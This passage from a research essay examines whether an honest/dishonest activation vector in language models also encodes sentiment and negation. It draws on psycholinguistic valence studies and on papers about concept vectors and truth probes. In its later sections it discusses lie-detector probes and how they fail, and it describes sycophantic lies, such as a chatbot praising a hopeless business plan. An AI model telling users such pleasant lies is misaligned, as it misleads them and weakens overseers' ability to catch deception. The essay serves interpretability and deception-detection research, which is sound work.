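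Estes and Adelman also concluded that the effect was a step at the middle of the scale, with extremely negative words no slower than slightly negative ones. In their reply, *Not All Negative Words Slow Down Lexical Decision and Naming Speed*, Larsen, Mercer and colleagues analyzed the same data and reported that negative words were slower among calm words, but that the difference largely disappeared among arousing ones.

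In *Automatic vigilance for negative words is categorical and general* (2008), Estes and Adelman traced this disagreement to the shape of the curve. Arousing words tend to be very negative or very positive, while calm words lie nearer the middle of the scale. If being negative slows responses by about 17 ms regardless of degree, a straight line fitted to the calm words must fall by that amount over a shorter stretch of the scale than one fitted to the arousing words, so it will be steeper. The fitted lines fell by 7.4 ms per point for calm words and 3.6 for arousing ones. When Estes and Adelman compared only two categories, the gap was between 16.1 and 17.5 ms at all three levels of arousal. The interaction was no longer significant, but it only just missed the 10% level, so their analysis does not rule it out.

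Kousta, Vinson and Vigliocco (2009) reached a third conclusion, that people respond faster to both negative and positive words than to neutral ones. They tested 40 negative, 40 neutral and 40 positive words in matched triplets. Other researchers replicated the result several times with the same 120 words, and Kousta and colleagues also found it in 1,446 words from the English Lexicon Project. Vinson, Ponari and Vigliocco (2014) reviewed this literature in *How does emotional content affect lexical processing?* and noted that very similar materials and methods had given apparently incompatible results.

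Kuperman, Estes, Brysbaert and Warriner (2014) then used ratings for more than 12,000 words and found that people responded steadily faster as words became more positive, with no abrupt change and no advantage for negative words. The effect was about 55 ms among the rarest words and close to zero among the most common.

| Analysis | Words | Result for negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen, Mercer and Balota, 2006 | 1,033 | no slower than neutral words |
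| Estes and Adelman, 2008 | 1,011 | slower than positive words, whatever the degree |
| Kousta and colleagues, 2009 | 120 | faster than neutral words |
| Kuperman and colleagues, 2014 | over 12,000 | slower than neutral words, and slower the more negative |

The larger sample helped partly because it was less selective. ANEW included many emotional words by design. Extremely negative words, those rated below 2, made up 4.8% of ANEW but only 0.7% of the larger set. These words are fairly common for negative words, so their frequency could speed up people's responses, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of strong emotion.

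Kuperman later checked how the 120 words used by Kousta and colleagues behaved in two large databases, one American and one British. Most of the words were in both, and they again showed an advantage for emotional words, although for negative words it was only a trend in the American data. The original result was therefore not a fluke of the participants, but it did depend heavily on the words. When Kuperman drew 5,000 random samples of 600 words from the American database, 3,916 showed a significant effect of valence. In 94% of those, people were faster on more positive words, and only 6% showed an advantage for both positive and negative words. The samples are not independent, since they all came from one database. Repeating an experiment on the same 120 words had mostly tested whether new participants behaved like the old ones.

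The question is not fully settled. *How does emotional content influence visual word recognition?* (Ferré, Sánchez-Carmona and colleagues, 2024) combined 23 studies with 823 participants and found no overall difference between negative and neutral words. People recognised positive words faster than neutral ones by 0.30 standard deviations, but there were strong signs of publication bias, and the estimate fell to about zero after correction. Analyses of thousands of words, which Ferré and colleagues could not include, mostly still find an advantage for positive words. One of these, *The role of individual differences in emotional word recognition* (2024), also found that people were slower on negative words, but less so when the words were arousing, as Larsen and colleagues had claimed. The 2014 analysis of 12,000 words had found no such interaction.

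### Norms, matched lists and crossed designs

Researchers can account for a property of a word only if someone has measured it. Psycholinguists have published large tables of such measurements, known as norms, which include:

- valence and arousal, which people rate on numerical scales. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) extended the ratings from ANEW's 1,034 words to nearly 14,000, and *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* (2023) covers 24,000 words in Dutch;
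- word frequency, for which many researchers now use SUBTLEX-US, a count based on 51 million words of American film and television subtitles. They take the logarithm, because the difference between one and ten occurrences per million matters far more than the difference between 101 and 110;
- age of acquisition, which is the age at which people think they learned a word. Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert (2012) collected estimates for about 30,000 English words;
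- and concreteness, or how far a word refers to something one can perceive, for which Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman published ratings in 2014.

Researchers can use these tables to match words one by one, pairing each negative word with a neutral word of the same length and about the same frequency. They can also match whole lists on average length and frequency. Matching one by one is stricter, because lists with equal averages may still contain quite different words.

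Software now does much of the search for suitable words. SOS (Armstrong, Watson and Plaut, 2012) fills the lists from a pool of candidates, then repeatedly swaps words, mostly keeping swaps that bring the lists closer to the researcher's targets. LexOPS, an R package (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020), lets the researcher set a tolerance for each property, such as the same number of letters and nearly the same frequency, and generates sets of words that meet those tolerances.

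In a crossed design, the researcher varies a second property instead of holding it constant. To separate valence from frequency, a researcher could use four lists: common negative, common positive, rare negative and rare positive words. Suppose the average times are 620, 615, 720 and 690 ms. The valence effect is then 5 ms for common words and 30 ms for rare ones, or 17.5 ms on average. Two lists matched at a medium frequency would give a single estimate of the effect and would not show that it depends on frequency. Fackrell and colleagues used a crossed design to vary the number of neighbours. Half of their negative words and half of their matched neutral words had no neighbours, and the rest had between 5 and 23.

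Both designs become harder as researchers discover more properties that influence word recognition, because the lists have to agree on each new property and fewer English words meet all the requirements. Cutler (1981) titled a paper on this problem *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, and asked in the subtitle whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990.

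Kuperman measured how difficult it is to match word lists on several properties at once. In each of 5,000 attempts, a program drew 40 negative, 40 neutral and 40 positive words at random from a set of 12,324. It then compared every pair of lists on nine properties, and also compared the positive and negative lists on arousal. Only three attempts produced lists with no significant differences. With a smaller British set of 6,742 words, only one attempt did. Less extreme cut-offs for "negative" and "positive" raised the number of successful attempts to 163 for the larger set and 46 for the British set.

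Some of these failures are due to the criterion. It requires 28 tests at the 5% level, and if those tests were independent, even lists from identical populations would pass all of them only 24% of the time. A deliberate search is also much better at finding matched words than random draws are, as the 40 triplets of Kousta and colleagues show. But the random draws suggest how unusual a well-matched set of words is.

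### Regression over thousands of words

Regression avoids the search for matched lists by using all the available words. For word i, the model might be

RT(i) = β₀ + β₁ valence(i) + β₂ log frequency(i) + β₃ length(i) + e(i)

The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the reaction time changes when valence rises by one point and the other properties stay the same. The analysis finds the combination of effects that best fits all the words together, so no two words need to match on every property except valence. It also uses the whole valence scale, whereas sorting words into two or three lists discards the valence differences within each list.

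This works only if the properties vary at least partly independently. If valence and frequency correlate at r, the variance of the estimated valence effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Kuperman found correlations of 0.18 in the American words and 0.28 in the British ones. Even the larger correlation raises the variance by only about 8%, so several thousand words are easily enough to separate the two effects. A correlation of 0.9 would make the variance more than five times as large. If every negative word in a sample had a prefix like "un-" or "dis-" and no positive word did, valence and negation would be perfectly correlated. A regression could not separate their effects in that sample, even if the researcher added more words of the same sort.

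Regression also depends on the researcher's assumptions about the shape of each effect. When Kuperman, Estes and colleagues assumed that valence had the same effect at every frequency, people appeared to respond faster to both negative and positive words than to neutral ones, as in the experiments of Kousta and colleagues. When they let the effect vary with frequency, the advantage for negative words disappeared. The second model fitted the data better, but a researcher who never thought of the interaction would have reported the first result, even with data on 12,000 words.

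Another limitation is that norms are imperfect measurements. Word counts from subtitles only approximate how often a particular participant has met a word, and ratings vary from person to person. Controlling for a noisy measure of frequency removes only part of the effect of frequency. If valence is correlated with the part that remains, the estimated effect of valence will include some of it. Regression also can't control for a property that nobody has measured.

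### What a matched list can hide

Matched words are often atypical. In the study by Fackrell and colleagues, the neutral words chosen to match the negative words had an average arousal rating of 5.06, compared with 4.53 for neutral words chosen without matching. A neutral word as arousing as a typical negative word is unusual, and it may also be unusual in ways the researcher has not checked. Restricting the sample in other ways can also change the results. In the 2014 analysis, arousal accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in lexical decision times over the whole set, but 1.4% among 1,083 one-syllable words.

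Researchers can also bias the outcome through the words they select, because many sets of words may satisfy the same matching criteria. Forster (2000) showed that researchers can sometimes guess which of two matched words people will recognise faster. An experimenter who expects negative words to be slow may therefore pick slow ones without meaning to. Selecting words with software reduces this risk, provided the researcher uses the first acceptable list instead of choosing among several.

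To check that word lists are matched, researchers typically run a significance test on each property and accept the match if p is above 0.05. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) object that such a test concerns the populations the words came from, while the confound depends on the actual words in the experiment. A non-significant result also does not show that two lists are equal.

With 40 words per list, a difference between the lists' averages is significant only if it exceeds about 0.44 standard deviations. If word length has a standard deviation of two letters, two lists could differ by almost 0.9 letters on average and still count as matched. At the 14 ms per letter that Estes and Adelman estimated, this would produce a difference of about 13 ms, close to the 15 ms they found for valence. The threshold is higher for smaller lists, which also tend to differ more by chance. Reporting the size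 of each difference and including the property in the analysis anyway is more informative.

Some confounding remained in the lists that passed Kuperman's tests. Of the 163 matched samples from the American database, 18 still had a significant correlation between valence and frequency across their 120 words, as did 15 of the 46 British samples. In these samples, the averages of the three lists were close enough to pass, but words with higher valence still tended to be more common.

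Larger lists would make the experiments more sensitive, but they are much harder to match. Kuperman calculated that an experiment with 40 words per list has only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size expected for valence. Raising the chance to 80% would take 198 words per list. None of the samples with 200 words per list passed the tests in either database, partly because a small difference in frequency that is not significant with 40 words per list becomes significant with 200.

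### From reaction times to activations

Using a language model avoids some of the practical difficulties of testing people. Participants in the English Lexicon Project each responded to about 3,400 strings of letters, so their times may reflect practice, fatigue and the words that came before. A model can process every word in a dictionary from a fresh start, and it will give essentially the same activations each time. Researchers therefore do not need to account for the sampling of participants, unless they want to generalise to other models. They still need to account for the sampling of words and every systematic difference between the two lists.

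Language models may require controls for different properties, however. Psycholinguists match words on length and neighbours because these affect how quickly people respond. A property with no measurable effect on people, such as whether a word takes "a" or "an", could still change a model's activations considerably. Human norms may also fit a model poorly. The relevant frequency for a model is how often a word appeared in its training text, which may differ from the word's frequency in film subtitles.

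A reaction time is also a single number, so opposite effects can cancel. If the words in one list are rarer but shorter than those in the other, the average times may be equal. In an activation, frequency and length can occupy different directions, so both differences would show up in the vector. In principle, researchers can then detect them separately, but the extra dimensions also create many more ways to find a spurious result. With only 40 words in each list and 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2-XL activation, some direction will almost always separate the lists perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the words at random.

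## Does an honest/dishonest vector encode sentiment?

An honest/dishonest vector very probably encodes sentiment, at least in part, because a model that has learned how English speakers use the two words is likely to represent "honest" as praise and "dishonest" as blame. It is harder to say how much of the vector is sentiment, because the best measurements come from token embeddings and from vectors built on whole stories.

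People's ratings of words suggest that almost any word pair for honesty will have a large difference in valence. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. They reduced dozens of these scales to three dimensions with little loss of information: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation is the main dimension, and Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found it again in a recent American survey, where it explained more of the variation among 301 words on 28 scales than any other dimension. "Graceful" and "peace" were at its good end, and "fraud" and "thief" were at its bad end, so words for people who deceive and steal are among the most negative.

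### Evaluation in token embeddings

Kozlowski and colleagues then looked for the same dimensions in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each scale they chose ten antonym pairs, such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. This is close to how researchers build an honest/dishonest vector, except that here no layer has processed the words yet.

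Many pairs of the resulting directions were nearly at right angles, but many others had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. Scales that people use in similar ways tended to have similar directions. When Kozlowski and colleagues scored the 301 words on all 28 directions, the first component was again evaluation, with bad–good as its strongest scale in all three model sizes. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated.

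The overlap also affected what the models wrote. Kozlowski and colleagues moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", which made the model more likely to answer "kind" when asked whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

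These results are about the words themselves, but vectors from the honesty template use activations from later tokens. The layers in between could carry the valence of the two words to those tokens more strongly or more weakly than the rest of their meaning.

### The leading component of 1,036 concept vectors

The most extensive evidence from a model's internal layers comes from vectors built from stories. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) chose 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts related to AI safety and had two language models write matched stories for each pair. Matched stories share a setting and characters, but one expresses the concept and the other its opposite. For each pair of concepts, the researchers averaged the activations over 1,000 stories per side and subtracted one mean from the other.

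They then scaled all 1,036 vectors to length 1 and looked for directions the vectors share. The leading component, which they interpret as valence, accounted for 23.8% of the total squared length in Qwen3-8B, 24.6% in gemma-2-9b and 22.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Because each vector has length 1, this share is also the average squared cosine between a concept vector and the component, so a typical cosine in Qwen3-8B is about √0.238, or 0.49.

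The average hides large differences between concepts. These are some of the examples from Llama-3.1-8B, where the third component, which the researchers call authenticity, held another 10.0%:

| Concept pair | Component | Cosine | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| earning trust / breaking trust | valence | +0.90 | 81% |
| collaboration / sabotage | valence | +0.87 | 76% |
| exploitation / mutual respect | valence | −0.80 | 64% |
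| revealing true preferences / masking them | authenticity | +0.78 | 61% |
| authenticity / inauthenticity | authenticity | +0.76 | 58% |
| telling people what they want / telling uncomfortable truths | authenticity | −0.62 | 38% |

Honesty is close in meaning to both trustworthiness and authenticity, but the vectors for these two concepts differ greatly in how much they encode sentiment. The vector for earning or breaking trust lies mostly along the valence component. The authenticity vector has 58% on its own component, so it can have at most 42% on valence, because the components are at right angles and a vector's shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

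The negative sign in the last row means that uncomfortable truths fall on the authentic side and telling people what they want to hear falls on the inauthentic side. Llama-3.1-8B thus has a direction, distinct from the valence component, that correctly separates unpleasant honesty from pleasant dishonesty.

Scherbakov and colleagues also grouped the vectors by their nearest neighbours. One group of 42 pairs, named "honesty & owning up", formed separately from a group for warmth and care. The vectors in the honesty group had an average cosine of 0.65 with each other in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. Vectors that encoded only valence would not have split into groups like these. But a fairly small component specific to honesty could produce the grouping, so the result doesn't put a useful upper limit on how much of the vectors is valence.

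### A cosine of 0.3 with review sentiment

A component is named after the concepts that lie furthest along it, and that name can be wrong. To check the interpretation, Scherbakov and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from Amazon reviews, without using the stories. They subtracted the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews. This direction separated the two kinds of review with an AUROC of 0.978. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen five-star review scores higher than a randomly chosen one-star review, so guessing would give 0.5. Two- and four-star reviews, which were not used to define the direction, also fell in the right order at every layer.

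In the middle layers, the review direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of the 1,036 concept vectors, and that average nearly coincides with the leading component. Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The agreement is therefore very unlikely to be accidental, and it supports the name "valence".

The cosine of 0.3 is much less impressive as a measure of how much sentiment the vectors contain. Squaring it gives the share of the average vector's squared length that lies along the review direction, which is only 9%. The AUROC of 0.978 doesn't change this, because it measures how well the review direction sorts reviews. The concept vectors could score much lower on the same task.

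The 9% also describes the average vector, not the individual vectors. Most of the pairs happen to name the desirable concept first, as in "earning trust / breaking trust", so their valence differences point the same way and add up, while much of what is specific to each concept averages out. Reversing a random half of the pairs would have shrunk the average and could have changed its direction, without changing how much valence each concept contains. The leading component would stay the same because it depends on squared projections.

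Another result in *From Stories to Features* is a reason to interpret a cosine of this size carefully. The stories were in five languages, and the contrast between a concept and its opposite pointed in a somewhat different direction in Mandarin than in the other four. Part of this difference was shared by all concepts, and that part had an absolute cosine of about 0.33 with the average concept vector at one middle layer. The average vector therefore overlaps with a peculiarity of the Mandarin stories about as much as with the sentiment of reviews. That peculiarity might involve valence, for instance if the Mandarin stories contrast good and bad behaviour more starkly, but the researchers did not test this.

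The 9% figure may be too low as an estimate of valence in general. Five-star and one-star reviews differ in more than how positive they are, since unhappy customers write about refunds and broken parts. Stories about trust and betrayal also involve a different kind of good and bad. Such differences lower the cosine even if both directions strongly encode sentiment. The true valence share of the average vector could be anywhere from the 9% estimated from reviews to nearly all of it, as the name of the leading component implies.

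None of these figures applies directly to "honest" and "dishonest" in a template. The valence of a story about lying comes partly from events, such as characters suffering from the lie, while the valence of "a dishonest person" comes from a single adjective.

### Valence in vectors for personality traits

Studies of personality have found a similar structure. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, each from responses the model wrote in the style of characters at opposite ends of a scale such as joyful–miserable. Two components, corresponding to social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variance. Rosenberg and colleagues had found the same two in human impressions in 1968, as a social good–bad axis and an intellectual good–bad axis. A model may thus have more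 than one way of representing that a person is good. An honest fool is good on the social axis and bad on the intellectual one, and a single valence direction would combine the two.

*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) compares personality traits with an axis for valence. Conscientiousness has a cosine of +0.42 with the axis, agreeableness +0.16 and neuroticism −0.21. Morality, the part of agreeableness closest to honesty, has only +0.09, so valence accounts for less than 1% of its squared length. This low figure may not mean that valence is a negligible confound, because the axis seems to measure how pleasant the subject matter is rather than whether people approve of the trait, and "honest" differs from "dishonest" mainly in approval. Sympathy, for example, has a cosine of −0.13, perhaps because descriptions of it are full of other people's suffering.

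In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) made a valence vector from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread, and made others for the value-neutral contrasts indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow. The valence vector was nearly at right angles to the other three, with cosines of at most 0.07 in absolute value. So a difference of means picks up valence when one side of the contrast is better than the other, as with honesty, but not for every contrast.

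### Is there one direction for sentiment?

To measure how much sentiment a vector contains, a researcher has to decide what counts as sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several methods found almost the same sentiment direction, and that 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives were enough to find it. The researchers didn't label the adjectives for the algorithm, which only sorted the activations into two groups. The resulting direction also gave sensible scores to the opening paragraphs of *Harry Potter* in French. If 60 adjectives in simple film reviews produce a clear sentiment direction, it would be surprising if a vector extracted from "honest" and "dishonest" in a template contained no sentiment.

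Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, used a model that produces one vector per sentence and subtracted the average vector for negative sentences from the average for positive ones. Scores along this direction correlated at 0.64 to 0.70 with people's ratings, even when the direction came from literary texts and the ratings from Facebook posts. However, neutral sentences lay to one side of the line between the two averages, so the sentences formed a curve rather than a straight line from bad to good.

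The curve may not matter much for "honest" and "dishonest", because both words are far from neutral and the line joins the curve's two ends. It matters more for vectors like Lindsey's, which compare a single word with mostly neutral ones and could pick up the curve's sideways shift along with the sentiment. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested only one model, a small one that does not generate text, so the curve may have a different shape in a chat model.

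Sentiment may also take up several dimensions. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) described each of three concepts by the ten directions that best captured the activations for a set of contrasting sentences. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine between two such sets, where 1 means that the sets span the same space. Sentiment overlapped with depression at about 0.34 and with political leaning at about 0.19. This order makes sense because depression is unpleasant, while political leaning is not clearly good or bad. But even the lower value probably includes something common to all English text, because they did not subtract the average activation first. A single direction present in both sets of ten adds 0.1 to the overlap.

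*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a related measure, called coverage, to compare sentiment with eight emotion directions:

coverage = ‖P s‖² / ‖s‖²

Here s is the sentiment direction and P s is the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the emotion directions. Replacing s with an honest/dishonest vector, and the emotion directions with several sentiment directions, would give the share of the vector that sentiment could account for. This share would be an upper estimate, because any honesty direction that happened to lie in the space spanned by the sentiment directions would also count as sentiment.

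The sentiment direction used for comparison may also have confounds. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced texts with an average valence of 7.29 on a ten-point scale, and steering towards anger produced 1.08. The angry texts were also profane and barely coherent, so the direction contained intensity as well as unpleasantness. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a subtler problem with a direction for good and bad outcomes in a text-based maze, where a wind carried the player onto a reward or a punishment. The direction worked about equally well whether the result was given as a number or as a sentence. But when the researchers fitted it to games that announced beforehand where the wind would blow, it lost about half to three quarters of its above-chance accuracy in games without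 the announcement. The outcome was the same and available to the model in both cases, so part of what looked like valence was information about the announcement.

### Four cells instead of two

A more direct approach is to test the honesty vector on honest but unpleasant statements and dishonest but pleasant ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, explains why such cases are needed. When a probe is fitted on data where the true answer always matches the answer the model was supposed to give, it may have learned to detect either one. Testing it on more data of the same kind cannot show which, so the test has to include cases where the two answers differ.

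Honesty and valence can combine in four ways. A sincere compliment is honest and pleasant, a tactless remark is honest and unpleasant, flattery is dishonest and pleasant, and malicious deceit is dishonest and unpleasant. The word pair "honest" and "dishonest" roughly compares a sincere compliment with malicious deceit, so both properties change together.

Write the score of a text on the reading vector as

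score = aH + bV

where H is +1 for honest and −1 for dishonest texts, V is +1 for pleasant and −1 for unpleasant ones, and a and b are how strongly the vector responds to each. These are the scores for four invented vectors:

| Cell | Honesty only (a = 3, b = 0) | Mostly honesty (a = 2, b = 1) | Mostly valence (a = 1, b = 2) | Valence only (a = 0, b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
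| Tactless | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Flattering | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deceitful | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

All four vectors score sincere texts at 3 and deceitful texts at −3, so testing only those two cells would show perfect separation even for the vector with no honesty component. The vectors differ in their scores for tactless and flattering texts. If tactless texts score higher than flattering ones, the vector responds more to honesty than to valence. Half the difference between the mean scores of the honest and dishonest cells estimates a, the honesty effect, and half the difference between the mean scores of the pleasant and unpleasant cells estimates b, the valence effect.

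The four scores can also show that a simple sum is the wrong model. Suppose a vector responds only to malicious deceit, scoring −3 there and 1 in each of the other cells. The averages would give a = 1 and b = 1, which looks like an even mixture. But if the two effects simply added, flattery and tactlessness would both score −1, halfway between sincerity and malicious deceit. Here they both score 1, the same as sincerity.

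The texts need to be chosen carefully. For example, a friend's concert could go well or badly, and the reply could be "You were wonderful" or "You were awful". This gives all four combinations of honesty and sentiment. Each reply and each account of the concert appears in one honest case and one dishonest case, so neither can explain an effect of honesty by itself. However, the reply matches the sentiment of the account only when it is honest, so a vector that only detected mismatched sentiment would also pass the test.

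Statements of general knowledge avoid this problem, because the model has to supply the facts itself. For example:

- "Vaccination ended smallpox" is true and pleasant;
- "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and unpleasant;
- "Smoking protects the lungs" is false and pleasant;
- "Vaccination caused smallpox" is false and unpleasant.

Each topic appears in one true statement and one false one, so topic is not correlated with truth or pleasantness. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) controls for topic similarly by checking whether a model's response changes sign between good and bad news based on the same prompt. People should still rate the statements for valence first, since "smoking" is an unpleasant word to many readers. Like psycholinguists' word lists, the test also needs dozens of items per cell.

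Filling the four cells with the adjectives themselves is less promising. A tactless person isn't necessarily honest, "flattering" can describe a dress, and "tactless" ends in a negative suffix. English has too few better words for averaging to remove these problems.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, have shown what tests of this kind can uncover. They collected eight probes for truth, lies or deception from earlier work and made three datasets in which truth runs against another property. In one of them, the model has to give its answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that really tracks obedience would prefer "[11]". The other two datasets set truth against how likely the answer is and against the beliefs of a character. Each of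 the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, although they had looked good on ordinary data. None of the three datasets varies sentiment, so how these probes would score flattery and tactless truths is still open.

### Is valence part of what honesty means?

Some would object to separating honesty from valence at all. Calling someone honest describes how they speak and also praises them for it. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick". If the evaluation is part of the meaning, a vector without it no longer represents honesty, and projecting out valence would remove part of the concept along with the confound.

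Kozlowski and colleagues have some evidence for this view. They applied a transformation that makes overlapping directions more independent, which earlier researchers had recommended to prevent side effects. The correlations between words' scores on the 28 scales and people's ratings then fell by about 20% on average. The overlap between "kind" and "good" had helped predict what people mean by "kind". The loss could be even greater for a concept like trust, where 81% of the vector's squared length lies along the valence component.

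Predicting ratings differs from detecting lies, though. People who like a word tend to rate it favourably on many scales, so a direction that includes general approval will match their ratings better, whether or not approval helps measure the particular property. A lie detector also has to work on flattery, such as a chatbot telling a user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant, which is one of the lies a developer would most like to catch. A vector that scores this reply as honest because it is kind will miss the lie, even though words for kindness and honesty are related in meaning.

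Results from probes suggest that this failure is a real possibility. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), researchers trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user. Sycophantic lies differ from plain falsehoods in several ways besides being pleasant, so valence may not be the reason. A probe trained on all five types and sycophantic lies together did well on each of them. The activations therefore contain the information needed to catch pleasant lies, but whether a probe used it depended on its training examples.

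The objection and the reply are also partly about different things. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) has separate ratings for a questionnaire item's valence (how pleasant the thing it describes would be) and its social desirability (how well that thing would reflect on the person in other people's eyes). A private struggle is unpleasant, but admitting to it may earn sympathy. Flattery is pleasant to hear but poorly regarded. Pleasantness is not part of the meaning of "honest", since a painful truth is no less honest than a welcome one, but approval may be. A researcher can therefore try to remove pleasantness from the vector without deciding whether approval should stay.

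Separating honesty from approval would take different examples, in which the two conflict. Nearly everyone approves of lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, and most people condemn truthfully revealing a friend's secret. A vector that scored the lie as honest and the disclosure as dishonest would be measuring whether people approve of the speaker.

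## Does it encode negation?

"Dishonest" means "not honest" but also expresses blame, so a vector built from "honest" and "dishonest" may also encode negation. No published experiment seems to measure how much, although one could easily have been missed in an appendix. The closest evidence comes from probes that classify sentences as true or false. Many early probes failed on sentences containing "not", and later work has explained much of that failure.

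### Prefixes and markedness

Some English antonyms differ by a negative prefix, as in "truthful" and "untruthful" or "moral" and "immoral", while others have separate roots, as in "honest" and "deceitful". The honesty vectors described so far all use a word with a negative prefix, either "dishonest" or "untruthful", so averaging them would not remove a component for negation.

Linguists call the more basic word of such a pair unmarked and the other one marked. The marked word has a narrower range of uses. "How honest is she?" is an open question, but "How dishonest is she?" presupposes that she is dishonest. The marked word is also usually the unfavourable one, and in a pair that differs by a prefix, it is the one with the prefix. English has "unhappy" and "unkind", but no "unsad" or "uncruel". Negation therefore nearly always comes with negative valence, with exceptions such as "unharmed"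 and "unselfish".

Antonyms also occur in similar contexts. For example, both "honest" and "dishonest" can describe a politician or an answer. Language models learn words from context, so their representations of antonyms have much in common. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that, in word vectors trained on Google News, adjectives had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 with their own "un-" forms, but only 0.17 with each other. These figures leave out the direction that best separates the plain words from the prefixed ones, so they measure what a pair shares apart from the prefix.

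Subtraction cancels most of this common content. The remainder may be small enough that a regular effect of the prefix makes up much of it. Word formation can have such regular effects. In *Derivational Morphological Relations in Word Embeddings*, Musil, Vidra and Mareček (2019) subtracted the vectors of Czech words from those of words derived from them, and used an algorithm to group the differences. The groups largely matched categories assigned by hand, such as words for a person who does something ("bake" and "baker").

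### What each hypothesis predicts

A researcher could test this by putting other words into the template and scoring them with the honest/dishonest vector. A vector that encodes only negation would give different scores from one that encodes only honesty. Valence needs its own set of predictions, because they match those for negation on many word pairs.

| Comparison | Honesty only | Negation only | Valence only |
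|---|---|---|---|
| honest / deceitful | "honest" higher | no difference | "honest" higher |
| happy / unhappy | no difference | "happy" higher | "happy" higher |
| like / dislike | no difference | "like" higher | "like" higher |
| happy / sad | no difference | no difference | "happy" higher |
| harmed / unharmed | no difference | "harmed" higher | "unharmed" higher |
| not dishonest / dishonest | "not dishonest" higher | "not dishonest" no higher | "not dishonest" probably higher |

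If the vector separates "happy" from "unhappy", it could encode either negation or valence. "Harmed" and "unharmed" are more informative, because the word with the prefix is the positive one.

"Not dishonest" contains two negations. A vector for negation would score it as low as "dishonest", or lower if the effects add up, and so give it the wrong sign, while a vector for honesty should score it near "honest". The score from a vector for valence is harder to predict, because words like "not" change the sentiment of a sentence without having strong sentiment of their own (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*).

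Even a perfect honesty vector might score "not dishonest" somewhat below "honest". People often say "not dishonest" when they are unwilling to say "honest". Models may also represent opposites such as honesty and dishonesty separately. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for one direction that identifies true statements and another that identifies false ones. Across 16 models, the two directions were not exact opposites, and they were less opposed for the probe that generalised better. A slightly lower score for "not dishonest" would therefore be weak evidence that the vector encodes negation, whereas a score close to that for "dishonest" would be strong evidence.

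The test should compare "a person who is not dishonest" with "a person who is honest" rather than with "an honest person", to keep the sentence structure the same. "A person who is not deceitful" is a useful control because it has only one negation.

### Early truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to tell whether a model "believes" a statement. The probe was a small neural network that took the activation near the end of the statement as input. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on LLaMA 30b's activations for true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a subject they had left out. They then negated statements from that subject, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half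 of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Layer (of 60) | Science facts | Negated science facts | Negated facts, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that ignored "not" would have got only about 18% of the negated facts right, because negation would have made its correct answers wrong. The actual scores were between this and chance, so the negation affected the probe but did not reliably reverse its answers. In the last column, the probe did little better than guessing, even though its training data also included the science facts in their original form and 550 negated statements about companies.

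Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements also separated negated statements, but with true and false reversed. In later layers, the directions for negated and un-negated statements were roughly at right angles, and in still later layers they lined up.

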